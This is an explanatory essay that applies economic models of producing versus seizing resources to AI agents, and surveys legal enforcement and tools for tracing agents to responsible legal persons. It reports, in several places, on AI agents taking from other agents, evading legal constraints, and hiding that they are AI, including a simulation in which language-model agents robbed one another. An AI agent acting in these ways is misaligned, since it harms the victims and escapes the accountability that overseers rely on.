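# Human legal enforcement and the anarchy assumption for AI agents

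## What models of production and taking assume about enforcement

In a production-appropriation model, each party splits its resources between producing goods and fighting over who gets them. These models usually make an anarchy assumption, which is that no third party enforces property or contracts between the parties. The assumption fits relations between sovereign states fairly well, but it looks odd for AI agents, which buy, sell and hold accounts in countries that have courts and police.

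An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Courts deal with legal persons, meaning the human beings and organisations that the law lets own property, sue and be sued, and an AI agent is not one. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that people have birth certificates and national identity numbers, while an agent needs a legal entity to sponsor it before it can use a bank or enter a binding agreement. So when one agent takes something from another, a court can hold nobody liable until someone connects the taker to a legal person. Hadfield and Koh observe that the identity and registration systems for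 making that connection do not yet exist.

Other papers give a similar picture. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes agents on the open internet that each serve their own user and negotiate through ad hoc channels, with no shared protocol, norms or way to settle disputes. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that agents may learn to evade the legal and social constraints that ordinarily limit opportunism. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets the strictest standard of the three, holding that law governs agents in practice only if a machine can establish the relevant legal facts, such as who stands behind an agent, at the time of the act. Human law mostly works after the event, but the prospect of being caught later may still deter a thief.

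There is also a case for assuming that agents can rely on legal enforcement. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) predicts that agents will use the law as well as be subject to it. In its example, a market-research agent buys data under a contract and, if the seller fails to deliver, files suit or demands a refund. The anarchy assumption would not hold for such an agent. How much this matters depends on how the models use the assumption.

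### The basic model

Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, a chapter for a handbook of political economy, sets out a simple version with two parties. Party i starts with resources R_i. It puts G_i of them into arming, which the economic papers call "guns", and the rest into output, or "butter". Each unit of resources left for production yields β_i units of output:

B_i = β_i (R_i − G_i)

Arming here means any resources that a party uses to take from others or defend against them, such as a country's weapons. For software agents, it might be computing time used to break into accounts or guard them. Arming produces nothing that anyone can consume.

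What arming buys is a better chance in the contest over output. The usual formula, the contest success function, is

p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m)

where p1 is party 1's probability of winning. If neither side arms, each has an even chance. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, that is, how strongly a lead in arming raises a party's share. A party with twice its rival's guns wins two times in three when m = 1, but only about 59 per cent of the time when m = 0.5. Skaperdas suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War had a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

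All output goes into a single pot, and the winner takes it. Party 1's expected payoff is therefore

W1 = p1 (B1 + B2)

with the matching expression for party 2. If the parties are risk neutral, caring only about the average result, one can equally read p1 as the share of the pot that party 1 carries off. Nothing in the formula gives a party any special claim to what it made itself. This is where the absence of courts enters the mathematics.

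Each party picks its level of arming while taking the other's as given. At equilibrium neither can gain by changing its own choice alone, which for party 1 requires

(∂p1/∂G1) (B1 + B2) = p1 β1

The left side is the gain from one more unit of arming, a slightly larger share of the whole pot. The right side is the output that unit would have produced, multiplied by p1 because party 1 would have kept only that fraction of it. Insecurity therefore reduces what a party gives up by arming, since a party that expects to lose half of its output gives up only half a unit for each unit it doesn't produce.

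Now let the two parties be identical, with resources R and β = 1. Differentiating the contest success function and setting G1 = G2 = G gives ∂p1/∂G1 = m/(4G). The pot is 2(R − G) and each side's chance is one half, so the condition becomes

(m/4G) × 2(R − G) = 1/2

which simplifies to m(R − G) = G, and hence to

G = mR/(1 + m)

Each party consumes what remains, R/(1 + m). Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) derive the same two results in their survey of the field, *Economics of Conflict*.

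If R = 100 and m = 1, each side spends 50 on arming and consumes 50. With secure property, each would spend nothing on arming and consume 100. Arming gains neither side anything because equal guns leave each with half the pot, the same share they would have if both were unarmed.

Neither party stops arming because changing its own level alone would leave it worse off. If party 2 stays at 50 and party 1 cuts its arming to 40, the pot grows to 110, but party 1's share falls to four ninths and it ends with just under 49. Raising its arming to 60 also leaves it slightly worse off, at about 49. Mutual disarmament is even less stable. If neither side armed and each expected 100, either could spend a single unit on arming and take the entire pot of 199.

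The loss depends on m. At m = 0.5, each side puts about 33 into arms and consumes 67. At m = 0.25, each puts in 20 and consumes 80. Economists often restrict m to 1 or less because above that level there may be no equilibrium in which each party chooses a single amount of arming.

### Why the less productive side arms more

The equilibrium condition has an awkward consequence once the parties differ. Party 1's cost of arming includes β1, its productivity. A party that is good at making things gives up a lot whenever it diverts resources to fighting, and a party that is bad at making things gives up little. The less productive side has, in the economists' phrase, a comparative advantage in guns. With both parties still producing something, the ratio of their arming is

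G2/G1 = (β1/β2)^(1/(m+1))

Suppose both parties hold 100 units of resources and m = 1, but party 1 is four times as productive. Party 1 then puts about 42 units into arms and party 2 about 83, so party 2 wins two thirds of the combined output of 250. Party 1 consumes about 83 under anarchy, nearly four fifths less than the 400 it would have consumed under secure property. Party 2 consumes about 167, up from 100.

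Skaperdas connects this result with the long history of poor, warlike peoples from Central Asia conquering richer settled states, but he cautions against taking it literally. With more general production functions, the less productive side need not end up stronger, though becoming more productive still strongly tends to reduce a party's power. He also cites work by Francisco Gonzalez in which a party may refuse a better technology, even if it is free, because adopting it would weaken its position.

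Differences in starting wealth matter little in the simple model. If one party starts with 130 and the other with 70, with equal productivity and m = 1, both still arm with 50 and consume 50. The poorer side puts a larger fraction of what it has into fighting, a tendency Jack Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace the full equality to two assumptions, risk neutrality and the absence of any complementarity between inputs or between goods. If either assumption fails, the richer side generally gains an edge. When applying the model to AI agents, this is a reason to trust the general finding about wasted resources more than any forecast of who wins.

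### What "anarchy" means

*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) defines anarchy as a system in which participants seize and defend resources "without regulation from above", and holds that such a system can have an order of its own, although the word ordinarily suggests chaos. In the basic model, anarchy means two things. The parties cannot write enforceable contracts, so only the other side's arms can make a party keep a promise to disarm. Nobody outside protects output, so all of it is open to capture.

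These conditions need not hold together. A world might protect some property while leaving agreements about arming unenforceable, and in later models part of the contested good can be secure. Textbook economics usually assumes the opposite extreme, perfect and costless enforcement, which Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) call "Nirvana" in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, borrowing Harold Demsetz's label. They regard that extreme as unrealistic too. They define conflict to include litigation and lobbying, where each side spends money to defeat the other before a judge or an official, and the same kind of contest function can describe these contests and armed conflict. A working court may therefore replace spending on weapons with spending on lawyers.

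Parties can still settle peacefully under anarchy. In the fuller version of the model, they first choose how much to arm, then negotiate, and fight only if talks fail. In the example with R = 100 and m = 1, if a fight would destroy a fifth of the output, each party can expect 40 from fighting and 50 from dividing the output peacefully, so both prefer to settle. Risk aversion strengthens this preference. So does complementarity, because land is of limited use to a winner who takes all of it but none of the workers.

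Each side keeps to the settlement because the other is armed, not because a third party enforces it, and in this example each still spends 50 on guns. An observer who saw no thefts between them might conclude that property was safe, without seeing that half of all resources went into keeping it safe. For the same reason, the absence of open taking among AI agents would be weak evidence of third-party enforcement.

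How much the parties arm in peacetime depends on how they expect to divide things. Skaperdas shows this with a fixed prize. Suppose the prize is worth 200, fighting would destroy a fifth of it, and m is still 1. If the parties divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning, each spends 50 on arming and nets 50. If each instead receives what it could expect from fighting plus half of what they save by not fighting, each spends 40 and nets 60. Under the second rule, a party's share depends less on its chance of winning, so it gains less by arming. Norms can therefore reduce waste under anarchy, with no authority to enforce them.

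Settlement can also fail between parties who understand their situation perfectly. In another of Skaperdas's examples, output is 100 in each of two periods and each side must spend 20 on guns. If they settle, each side gets 30 per period. Fighting in the first period destroys 20 units and leaves each side with 20 on average, but it eliminates the loser, and the winner gets the full 100 in the second period without needing guns. Each side can therefore expect 50 in the second period if they fight, compared with 30 if they settle. Both prefer to fight if they value the future at more than half as much as the present. Patience therefore leads to war in this example, although it helps cooperation in many repeated games.

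Hirshleifer also argued that anarchy is fragile. It lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above what the parties need to survive; otherwise it may give way to formless disorder or to hierarchy. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which anarchy among language-model agents gave way to something like hierarchy. Nine agents were placed in a world of scarce food and land where they could farm, trade or rob. They began by robbing one another and later submitted to a single sovereign in return for protection. But the designers had left out courts and had prompted the agents to want survival, peace and status. The experiment is therefore evidence of how such agents behave under anarchy, but it can't show whether agents working in the real economy are under anarchy.

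### Where the models came from

In 1954, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo published what seems to be the first model of the choice between producing and taking, in a book on economic development. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, it had no discernible influence. Interest revived in the 1970s, when economists who applied their tools to politics began to study life without government, as Powell and Stringham (2009) recount in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*. Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer's article on anarchy and the distribution of property appeared in 1974.

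From 1988 onward, Hirshleifer wrote a series of papers centred on the trade-off between production and arms. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*, showed that two parties can cooperate even if they meet only once, and that one can dominate the other while they cooperate. In 1995, Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim modelled attack and defence separately. In their model, a party that fortifies its property first can deter any challenge if attack is ineffective enough, which makes its claims fully secure without a state.

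The parties in these papers can be individuals, tribes or nations. The research is not mainly about relations between states, though Skaperdas uses two countries as his example. The anarchy assumption is nearly accurate for countries, because international law exists but no higher authority can make states obey it. The principals of AI agents, however, live under governments that can seize their property, so for agents the assumption has to mean that courts exist but fail to reach the taking in question.

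Enforcement can also fail inside states. Skaperdas and Vaidya write that organised crime grows where enforcement is missing because the law bans a trade, the people involved are far from the seat of government, or the state has collapsed. Italy had courts throughout the period from 1975 to 2007, but they cite an estimate by Paolo Pinotti that a surge in mafia activity lowered output per head in two southern regions by 16 per cent over those years, compared with a statistical model of the same regions without the surge.

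## Adding an enforcer to the model and measuring its strength

Italy's courts protected only some property, and enforcement probably protects only some of the property that AI agents handle, so it makes sense to treat enforcement as a quantity. An enforcer is a third party that can return property to its owner or punish the taker, such as a court, or a bank that reverses a payment. The model can represent its strength as a single number, the protected share s, which is the expected fraction of output that enforcement keeps with or returns to its owner. The share ranges from s = 0 under anarchy to s = 1 under the perfectly secure property of textbook economics.

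### How protection changes arming

Take two identical parties, each with resources R and a productivity of 1. Each keeps the fraction s of its own output whatever happens, and the remaining 1 − s goes into the pot. Party 1's expected payoff becomes

W1 = s B1 + (1 − s) p1 (B1 + B2)

It doesn't matter here whether enforcement prevents a taking or undoes it later. A loser who recovers the fraction s of its output ends up as well off as one who never lost that fraction, if recovery is free and delay does no harm.

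An extra unit of arming still raises party 1's share of the pot, but the pot is smaller. The same unit, left in production, would have yielded output of which party 1 keeps s for certain and p1 of the rest. At equilibrium the two balance:

(1 − s)(∂p1/∂G1)(B1 + B2) = s + (1 − s) p1

Setting G1 = G2 = G turns the left side into (1 − s)(m/4G) × 2(R − G) and the right side into (1 + s)/2. Solving for G gives

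G = (1 − s)mR / [(1 + s) + (1 − s)m]

When m = 1 this is simply (1 − s)R/2. The general formula is an illustration derived from the basic model, not a result taken from the literature, and it inherits all of that model's simplifications. For R = 100 it gives these levels of arming, to the nearest unit:

| Protected share s | m = 1 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 33 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 38 | 23 | 13 |
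| 0.5 | 25 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by 1 + s gives the anarchy result, mR/(1 + m), with m replaced by m(1 − s)/(1 + s). Enforcement therefore affects arming in the same way as a less decisive contest. With m = 1, protecting half of output has the same effect as cutting decisiveness to one third. Someone who observes only that a group of agents spends little on attack and defence can't tell whether the courts are working or attacks are ineffective.

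Partial protection also helps the more productive party most. In the earlier case, where each party has 100 units of resources, m = 1 and party 1 is four times as productive, party 1 consumes about 83 under anarchy and party 2 about 167. With half of output protected, they consume about 221 and 175. Both gain, but party 2 would get only 100 if property were completely secure, so it has reason to welcome a weak enforcer and oppose a strong one.

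### Published models of partly secure property

*Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) analyses the case m = 1, with two parties who each have a secure fraction σ of their output and may fight over the rest. If fighting destroys nothing and neither party runs short of resources, each spends (1 − σ)/4 of their combined resources on arms. For equal parties, this is again (1 − s)R/2, with s = σ. Garfinkel and Syropoulos say their results are qualitatively the same for any m up to 1.

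In their model, the odd result that rich and poor consume the same amount under anarchy disappears when half of output is secure. With resources of 130 and 70, both parties still arm equally, with 25 each, but the richer one consumes 90 and the poorer one 60. A party with less than a quarter of the combined resources would rather fight over the insecure output than live in peace on what it can make itself.

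In this model, imperfect enforcement can't end arming altogether if fighting destroys nothing. Suppose half of output is secure (s = 0.5) and neither of two equal parties arms, so that each consumes 100. Either could spend one unit on arming, win all the insecure output and end up with 149. But if a fight would destroy a fifth of all output, secure and insecure alike, unarmed peace between equals becomes stable once three quarters of output is secure. Even then, open conflict remains a possible equilibrium, so the parties have to be able to talk beforehand and settle on peace.

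The protected share is an input that someone has to supply. In Grossman, in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, security is instead an outcome of the parties' own efforts. Each party divides its time between production, defending its own claim and challenging the other's. An owner who spends h on defence against a challenge of g keeps the fraction

1 / (1 + θg/h)

of the claim. The parameter θ measures how effective challenging is relative to defending. It reflects technology, but also institutions such as legal ownership. At equilibrium each side spends as much on defence as on challenge, so owners keep 1/(1 + θ) of what they claim, which is two thirds when θ = 0.5 and four fifths when θ = 0.25.

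Each measure can be converted into the other. In the protected-share model, an owner ends up with s plus half of the remainder, or (1 + s)/2. Setting this equal to 1/(1 + θ) gives θ = (1 − s)/(1 + s), the same factor that scaled down decisiveness above. A protected share of 0.5 corresponds to a θ of one third.

Grossman also considers institutions that add a fixed amount to every owner's defence. If that amount is large enough, nobody challenges even an owner who spends nothing, and property is fully secure. The formula for G has no such threshold. Arming reaches zero only at s = 1, so the formula may overstate arming where enforcement is already strong. Secure property is also not always evidence of a working legal system. Grossman suggests that locking their doors is probably the most important thing people do to secure their property, even in an advanced state.

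Private security of this kind uses resources even when fortifications deter every attack, as they can in Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995). Their *Predation and Accumulation* (1995) finds that generations that spend resources on deterring predators accumulate capital more slowly than earlier generations that tolerated some predation. This spending belongs under G, not s.

### Two routes to recovery

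A victim can recover in two ways. The asset route freezes or returns the thing taken, and it need not identify the taker. The person route holds a legal person liable, which works even after the thing taken is gone. Neither can start until someone notices the taking. Let d be the chance that this happens, a the chance that the asset route then succeeds and b the chance that the person route does. The chance that both fail is (1 − a)(1 − b), so

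s = d[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)]

Some hypothetical numbers show how this works. Suppose victims notice nine takings in ten, so d = 0.9. On the asset route, investigators can follow the property to where it now sits in 80 per cent of cases, and in 30 per cent of those an intermediary freezes it in time. (An intermediary is a private firm, such as a bank, token issuer or cloud provider, that an agent depends on and that can cut it off.) This makes a = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. On the person route, someone connects the agent to a legal person half of the time, a court holds that person liable in 60 per cent of those cases, and the victim collects on 70 per cent of the judgments. So b = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. Then

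s = 0.9 × (1 − 0.76 × 0.79) ≈ 0.36

With R = 100 and m = 1, arming falls from 50 to 32 and each party's consumption rises from 50 to 68. Each step on the person route has at least an even chance of succeeding, but every step has to succeed, so the whole route works only about one time in five.

The formula can also show which improvement would help most. Noticing every taking would raise s only to 0.40. Doubling the chance of a timely freeze, from 0.3 to 0.6, would raise s to 0.53 and cut arming to about 23. Connecting every agent to a legal person would raise s to 0.50 and cut arming to about 25.

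The calculation treats the two routes as independent, which is doubtful. A taker skilled enough to hide who it works for is probably also good at moving the proceeds quickly, so the routes will tend to fail together. In the worst case, the person route succeeds only where the asset route also does, so s is 0.22 and arming is 39. If the two never succeeded in the same case, s would be about 0.41 and arming about 30.

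The formula also assumes that a victim who succeeds by either route recovers everything. If a successful victim got back only half, after legal fees and delay, s would be 0.18 and arming would be 41. The formula treats s as fixed too, although takers can spend money on concealment and choose the victims least likely to recover. An average over all property will therefore overstate how well the property that takers target is protected.

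### Deterrence and the limit on penalties

Enforcement that only returns property leaves theft profitable. In the example, a taker keeps an average of 64 cents of each dollar taken, and when a victim recovers the money, the taker loses only what it spent on the attempt. Software that can make thousands of attempts may spend very little on each one.

The usual economic account of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. A would-be offender compares the gain from an offence with its expected cost, which is the probability of being caught multiplied by the severity of the punishment. Only the person route can impose a punishment, because freezing an asset takes away the gain and nothing more. Let g be the value taken and F the penalty on top of giving it back. Taking stops being profitable when

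d b F ≥ (1 − s) g

In the example, d × b is 0.189 and 1 − s is 0.64, so F must be about 3.4 times g. An agent's principal who is caught with $10,000 of someone else's money would have to return it and pay another $34,000. If every potential taker faced that penalty and responded to it, no one would have a motive to take, even with s at only 0.36.

The improvements rank differently when the goal is deterrence. Doubling the chance of a timely freeze lowers the necessary penalty from 3.4 to about 2.5 times the gain, whereas connecting every agent to a legal person lowers it to 1.3 times, although the two had nearly the same effect on recovery. Deterrence becomes impractical where agents are almost untraceable. If b were 0.02 and the other values stayed the same, the penalty would have to be about 43 times the gain.

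Becker concluded that rare but severe punishment is a cheaper deterrent than likely but light punishment. The evidence casts doubt on this. *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (2015), from the University of Michigan Population Studies Center, reports Michael Mueller-Smith's finding that long prison sentences often turn inmates into career criminals. That effect has little bearing on fines against companies. A bigger doubt in the case of agents is that the penalty falls on the principal, so it affects what an agent does only if the principal or the agent's designer makes the agent take liability into account.

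Even a principal who does think about liability can't lose more than they have. Someone who can't pay what a court orders, and so isn't deterred by it, is judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986. To a person with $10,000, an order to pay $44,000 is no worse than an order to pay $10,000. People in this position take too little care and too many risks. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because it would partly cover losses that otherwise fall on their victims.

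This limits the penalties in the example. Restitution and penalty together come to about 4.4 times the amount taken, so a principal with $10,000 within a court's reach can cover them only for takings up to about $2,300. Taking more than that increases the possible gain without increasing the possible loss. The 70 per cent chance of collecting also applied only to the amount taken, and the chance of collecting 4.4 times as much must be lower. The penalty therefore has to be more than 3.4 times the amount taken, and raising it makes collection even harder.

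A principal can choose to be judgment-proof by running an agent through a company that owns almost nothing. Lawmakers can respond by requiring minimum assets or insurance. Going after the stolen assets avoids this problem, since freezing a stolen million dollars works just as well when the taker has no other money.

### Whether the parties would create an enforcer themselves

The work discussed so far takes the enforcer as given. Other economists have asked whether people living under anarchy would set one up, and whether doing so would make them better off.

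In *Make us a king* (Grossman 2002), each person chooses to be a producer or a predator, and producers divide their resources between production and guarding. Here θ measures how effective predators are. Under anarchy, there are θ predators for each producer, and producers devote θ units of resources to guarding for each unit they put into production. If each person starts with resources X, everyone consumes X/(1 + θ)². When θ = 1, half the population are predators, producers devote half their resources to guarding, and everyone consumes X/4.

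Producers guard too little because each ignores the benefit to the others of discouraging people from becoming predators. If a state forces everyone to guard slightly more, predation becomes unprofitable, nobody chooses it, and consumption rises to X/(1 + θ), or half of X when θ = 1. But if a king taxes for his own benefit, producers consume only about 12 per cent of X when θ = 1, less than under anarchy. Once θ exceeds about 3, everyone is better off under even this king than under anarchy, partly because he has to keep taxes low enough to stop his subjects from turning to predation.

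The state in this model organises defence, much as a platform might require every account to meet a security standard. It does not return stolen property or punish predators. Grossman notes that an extended model could include catching and punishing predators, which would work by making predation less attractive rather than by making property harder to take.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) looks at enforcement without a ruler. Players can pay for guns or contribute to shared security, which makes everyone's output harder to steal. If players make all their choices at once, nobody contributes to security. Contributing protects a player's own output, but it also makes that player's thefts less successful, and the two effects cancel out.

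The result improves if the players can commit their contributions before they decide how much to arm. Suppose each has 100 units, owners have no natural advantage in defence, and production is valuable enough to be worthwhile. Two players each give 33 units to shared security, buy no guns and put 67 into production, compared with 50 under anarchy. The arrangement barely works with ten players. Each gives 9 units to security, still spends 73 on guns and puts 18 into production, and owners keep only a fifth of their output. A benevolent king could tax the same ten people, eliminate guns and leave each with 53 units for production. A despotic king would also eliminate guns but leave each with 10, the same as under anarchy, and keep the surplus.

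Boyce and Bruner link the effect of numbers to the California gold rush. From 1848, miners met to set the size of claims and helped one another keep out "claim jumpers". Another 40,000 people arrived in 1849, free-riding grew, and claims became harder and harder to protect. Cooperation over irrigation in medieval Valencia held up better because each farmer was waiting for the previous one to finish with the water, and so had a reason to watch for waste.

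In a model by Konrad and Skaperdas, self-government is best for the population but hard to sustain. More often, lords compete as rival protectors, and their competition can use up everything that collective protection saves, leaving people no better off than without a state. These results give little reason to expect a large and changing population of AI agents to build its own enforcer out of voluntary contributions. Any protection the agents have will more likely come from existing institutions.

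### Laboratory experiments

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, tested a version of Grossman's model of producers and predators on undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. They ran three sessions without a government and three with one, each lasting 30 rounds. In every round, ten players chose to be predators or producers, neutrally labelled "Type A" and "Type B", and earned money according to a payoff table. In the sessions without a government, producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. In the sessions with a government, an eleventh player earned the same as a producer. This player set a single level of defence for all producers and announced it before the others chose their roles.

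With θ at 3.4, the theory predicts seven predators out of ten under anarchy and none under the government. The students came close. These are averages over the last ten rounds:

| | Predators out of 10 | Share of producers' time spent on defence |
|---|---|---|
| Without a government | 7.47 | 0.56 |
| With a government | 0.57 | 0.79 |

Players earned an average of $28.60 over a whole session without the government and $34.95 with it. The anarchic sessions were also more erratic. In one of them, producers spent only 29 per cent of their time on defence in the last ten rounds. In two rounds of that session, all ten players chose to be predators, so nobody produced anything.

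The players acting as government took about ten rounds to find the level of defence that deters predation, which was 80 per cent. All three later tried lowering it to 70 per cent, hoping that the others would keep producing and everyone would earn more. Each time, between four and eight players switched to predation. Players in these sessions refrained from predation only while it was unprofitable, so it would be risky to relax protection just because a group of agents has stopped stealing.

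The experiment tests Grossman's kind of state, so it is evidence about compulsory defence. No player got stolen output back or paid a penalty, so we can't tell from the results how much a given protected share would reduce arming. Each side of the comparison had only three sessions, so the exact averages deserve less weight than the size of the gap between them.

Other experiments support the models' predictions about the technology of conflict. Duffy and Kim describe one by Yvonne Durham, Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith in which pairs of subjects produced less when the rules favoured appropriation, and another by John Carter and Charles Anderton in which predation increased when it was more effective. Letting people organise their own protection has been less successful. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012), subjects could use their endowment to earn, plunder or guard against plunder.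 Some could also form groups and pool resources, but this did not increase cooperation.

How much of this applies to software agents depends on why the students behaved as they did. In Duffy and Kim's anarchic sessions, students chose the role that would earn them the most, given their own forecasts, in about 77 per cent of rounds. An agent built to maximise earnings might do so more consistently, in which case the theory would predict agents' behaviour better than students'. But training can also restrain agents from stealing for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

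Agents may also resemble one another more than students do. Anarchy in this game is stable only because some players produce while others steal. Ten copies of one AI model, given the same information, might all make the same choice, and if they all chose to steal, no one would produce anything to take.

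## Tracing an agent to the person responsible for it

The person route in the worked example started from a guess that someone connects a thieving agent to a legal person half of the time. To make that connection, an investigator has to find out which running piece of software acted, whose account it used, who authorised it, and who answers for it in law. Suppose an agent on a trading site drains another customer's balance. The investigator might learn from the site's logs that the requests came from one process on a rented server, which had logged in as an employee of a small import firm. The employee's manager might have set the agent its task, and the firm might be legally liable. But if someone had stolen the employee's password, the investigator would have the right server, and the employee, the manager and the firm would all be innocent.

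*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which tells one agent apart from another as a lasting unit with coherent goals. A victim who wants money back needs only thin identity, because a firm that has to repay what its agents take must do so whichever agent took it. Thick identity matters more to someone who wants to shut down the right agent or decide whether to deal with it again.

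An agent identifier is a credential that links an agent to information about it, ideally including the legal person responsible for the agent. Most identifiers now in use do not identify that person.

### What existing tools can identify

On the open web, the main way to trace an agent is through signed requests, for which Web Bot Auth is the emerging standard. An operator publishes one cryptographic key and keeps a matching key secret. Its agent signs part of each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that such a signature authenticates the sender behind a claimed agent identity, though an ordinary script could use the same identity. A valid signature from OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent therefore lets a victim trace the request to OpenAI, which would have to find the customer in its records.

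Workload credentials identify running processes inside an operator's own systems. Under SPIFFE, the most mature framework of this kind, an issuing service checks a running process's properties and gives it a short-lived certificate. This can distinguish one process from thousands of others running the same agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the certificate shows a trusted process is running but doesn't guarantee anything about what it will do next.

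OAuth is a standard that lets someone give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. The service issues a token that shows whose account the software is using and what the account holder allowed. The software also has a client ID, but *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) classes this as a local identifier, which means something only in the domain that issued it. Otsuka and co-authors find that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but cannot follow a chain in which one agent passes work to another.

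Google developed the Agent2Agent protocol so that agents can find and message one another. It uses "agent cards" that describe what an agent can do. A signature on the card shows that nobody has altered it. The protocol leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other systems.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on blockchains, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent without permission. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that each entry is a token that belongs to a cryptocurrency wallet, and that the owner can transfer it. After a transfer, the wallet that holds the token may belong to someone who had nothing to do with the agent's earlier acts.

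When an agent uses these tools honestly, they establish roughly the following:

| Tool | Software instance | Account | Authorisation | Legal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | No | The operator that holds the key | No | Only through the operator's records |
| Workload credential | Yes | The operator's own system | No | No |
| OAuth token | No | Yes, at one service | Yes, for one step | Only if the service checked its customer |
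| Agent2Agent card | No | No | No | No |
| ERC-8004 entry | No | A wallet | No | No |

### How many agents carry a useful identifier

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on residential or local connections. Signing may have spread since then, but the standard is unfinished. *terms.txt* (2026) cites the signing protocol and its key registry as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

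Identification is also poor inside companies. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys, the secret strings that give software access to a service. Other organisations let agents use employees' credentials. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned that an agent's actions then look the same as the employee's in every log. Members of its group reported private equity firms whose AI assistants log in to email as partners of the firm, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. A victim could still trace such an agent to the firm, but the firm might be unable to tell whether the employee or the agent had acted.

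The most thorough measurements are of ERC-8004, which had more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Xiong's team found a valid registration file and at least one live service for 3 per cent of agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base. On Ethereum, nearly half of all registrations came from 446 batch transactions, one of which created 182 agents, and the top 1 per cent of wallets owned 58.5 per cent of the agents.

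The standard's reputation records were also unreliable. Faking or destroying a reputation cost a median of about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. Between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the chain, showed signs of being coordinated false accounts. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements in which a single top score was enough to raise the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. A victim may therefore learn almost nothing from a registry, even a large one.

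### Proposals that add a legal person

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as an individual Boeing 747 has its own ID. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) add the legal person through what they call identity binding. Someone authenticates a human or a company, then links that identity to an agent or its actions. The ID carries the link, along with any certificates about how the agent behaves. Car registration works similarly. A witness to an accident needs only the number plate, and the authorities can look up the owner.

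Hadfield and Koh note that Athenians had to register as citizens before they could own land or enforce a contract in court, and that modern firms must register before they can sue or be sued. They see two ways to extend registration to agents. A state could require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered human or organisation accountable for everything it does. An injured party would then know whom to sue, though courts are reluctant under existing law to hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control. Alternatively, the law could make the agent itself a legal person, with assets in its own name that a court could seize.

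Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, that combines features of both. It would own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, while tying the AI's actions to a human owner. They expect A-corps to respond rationally to liability. If they do, that would ease the problem that penalties fall on the principal and may never influence the agent.

*Law at the Speed of AI* sets out the most detailed design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Its example is a payment between "Alice", a bank's payments agent, and "Bob", the treasury agent of one of the bank's corporate customers. Under current arrangements, each agent holds keys and tokens that let it connect to the other's systems, but neither can read the documents that limit what each may do for its company. If the companies later dispute the payment, neither has a record linking the payment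 to a particular agent and that agent's authority.

Under AULA, each company would register its agent. The entry would bind the agent to an identified legal person and to a cryptographic record of the system's identity and state, but the public part would omit the person's name. The company would then write the agent's limits into documents that pair ordinary legal text with clauses a computer can evaluate.

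Software called the legal interlock checks each act against those clauses before it happens. It can allow, deny or escalate the act, or forward it for a decision elsewhere. The agent also presents a signed credential, which the other side verifies against the registry without seeing the company's internal documents. Afterwards, the system compares the two sides' records of what they checked.

Each sub-agent has its own entry under its creator's entry, and its credential can't grant more authority than its creator has. Revoking an agent's authority also ends the authority of every sub-agent it created. A sub-agent's acts remain attributable to the same legal person even after the sub-agent no longer exists, so a principal can't escape liability by using short-lived sub-agents.

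AULA covers all four questions and is the only scheme here that checks an agent's authority before it acts. But it is mainly a design. The paper describes its method for controlling copies as conceptual, and leaves to future simulations whether the method would work and what it would cost.

### Official standards

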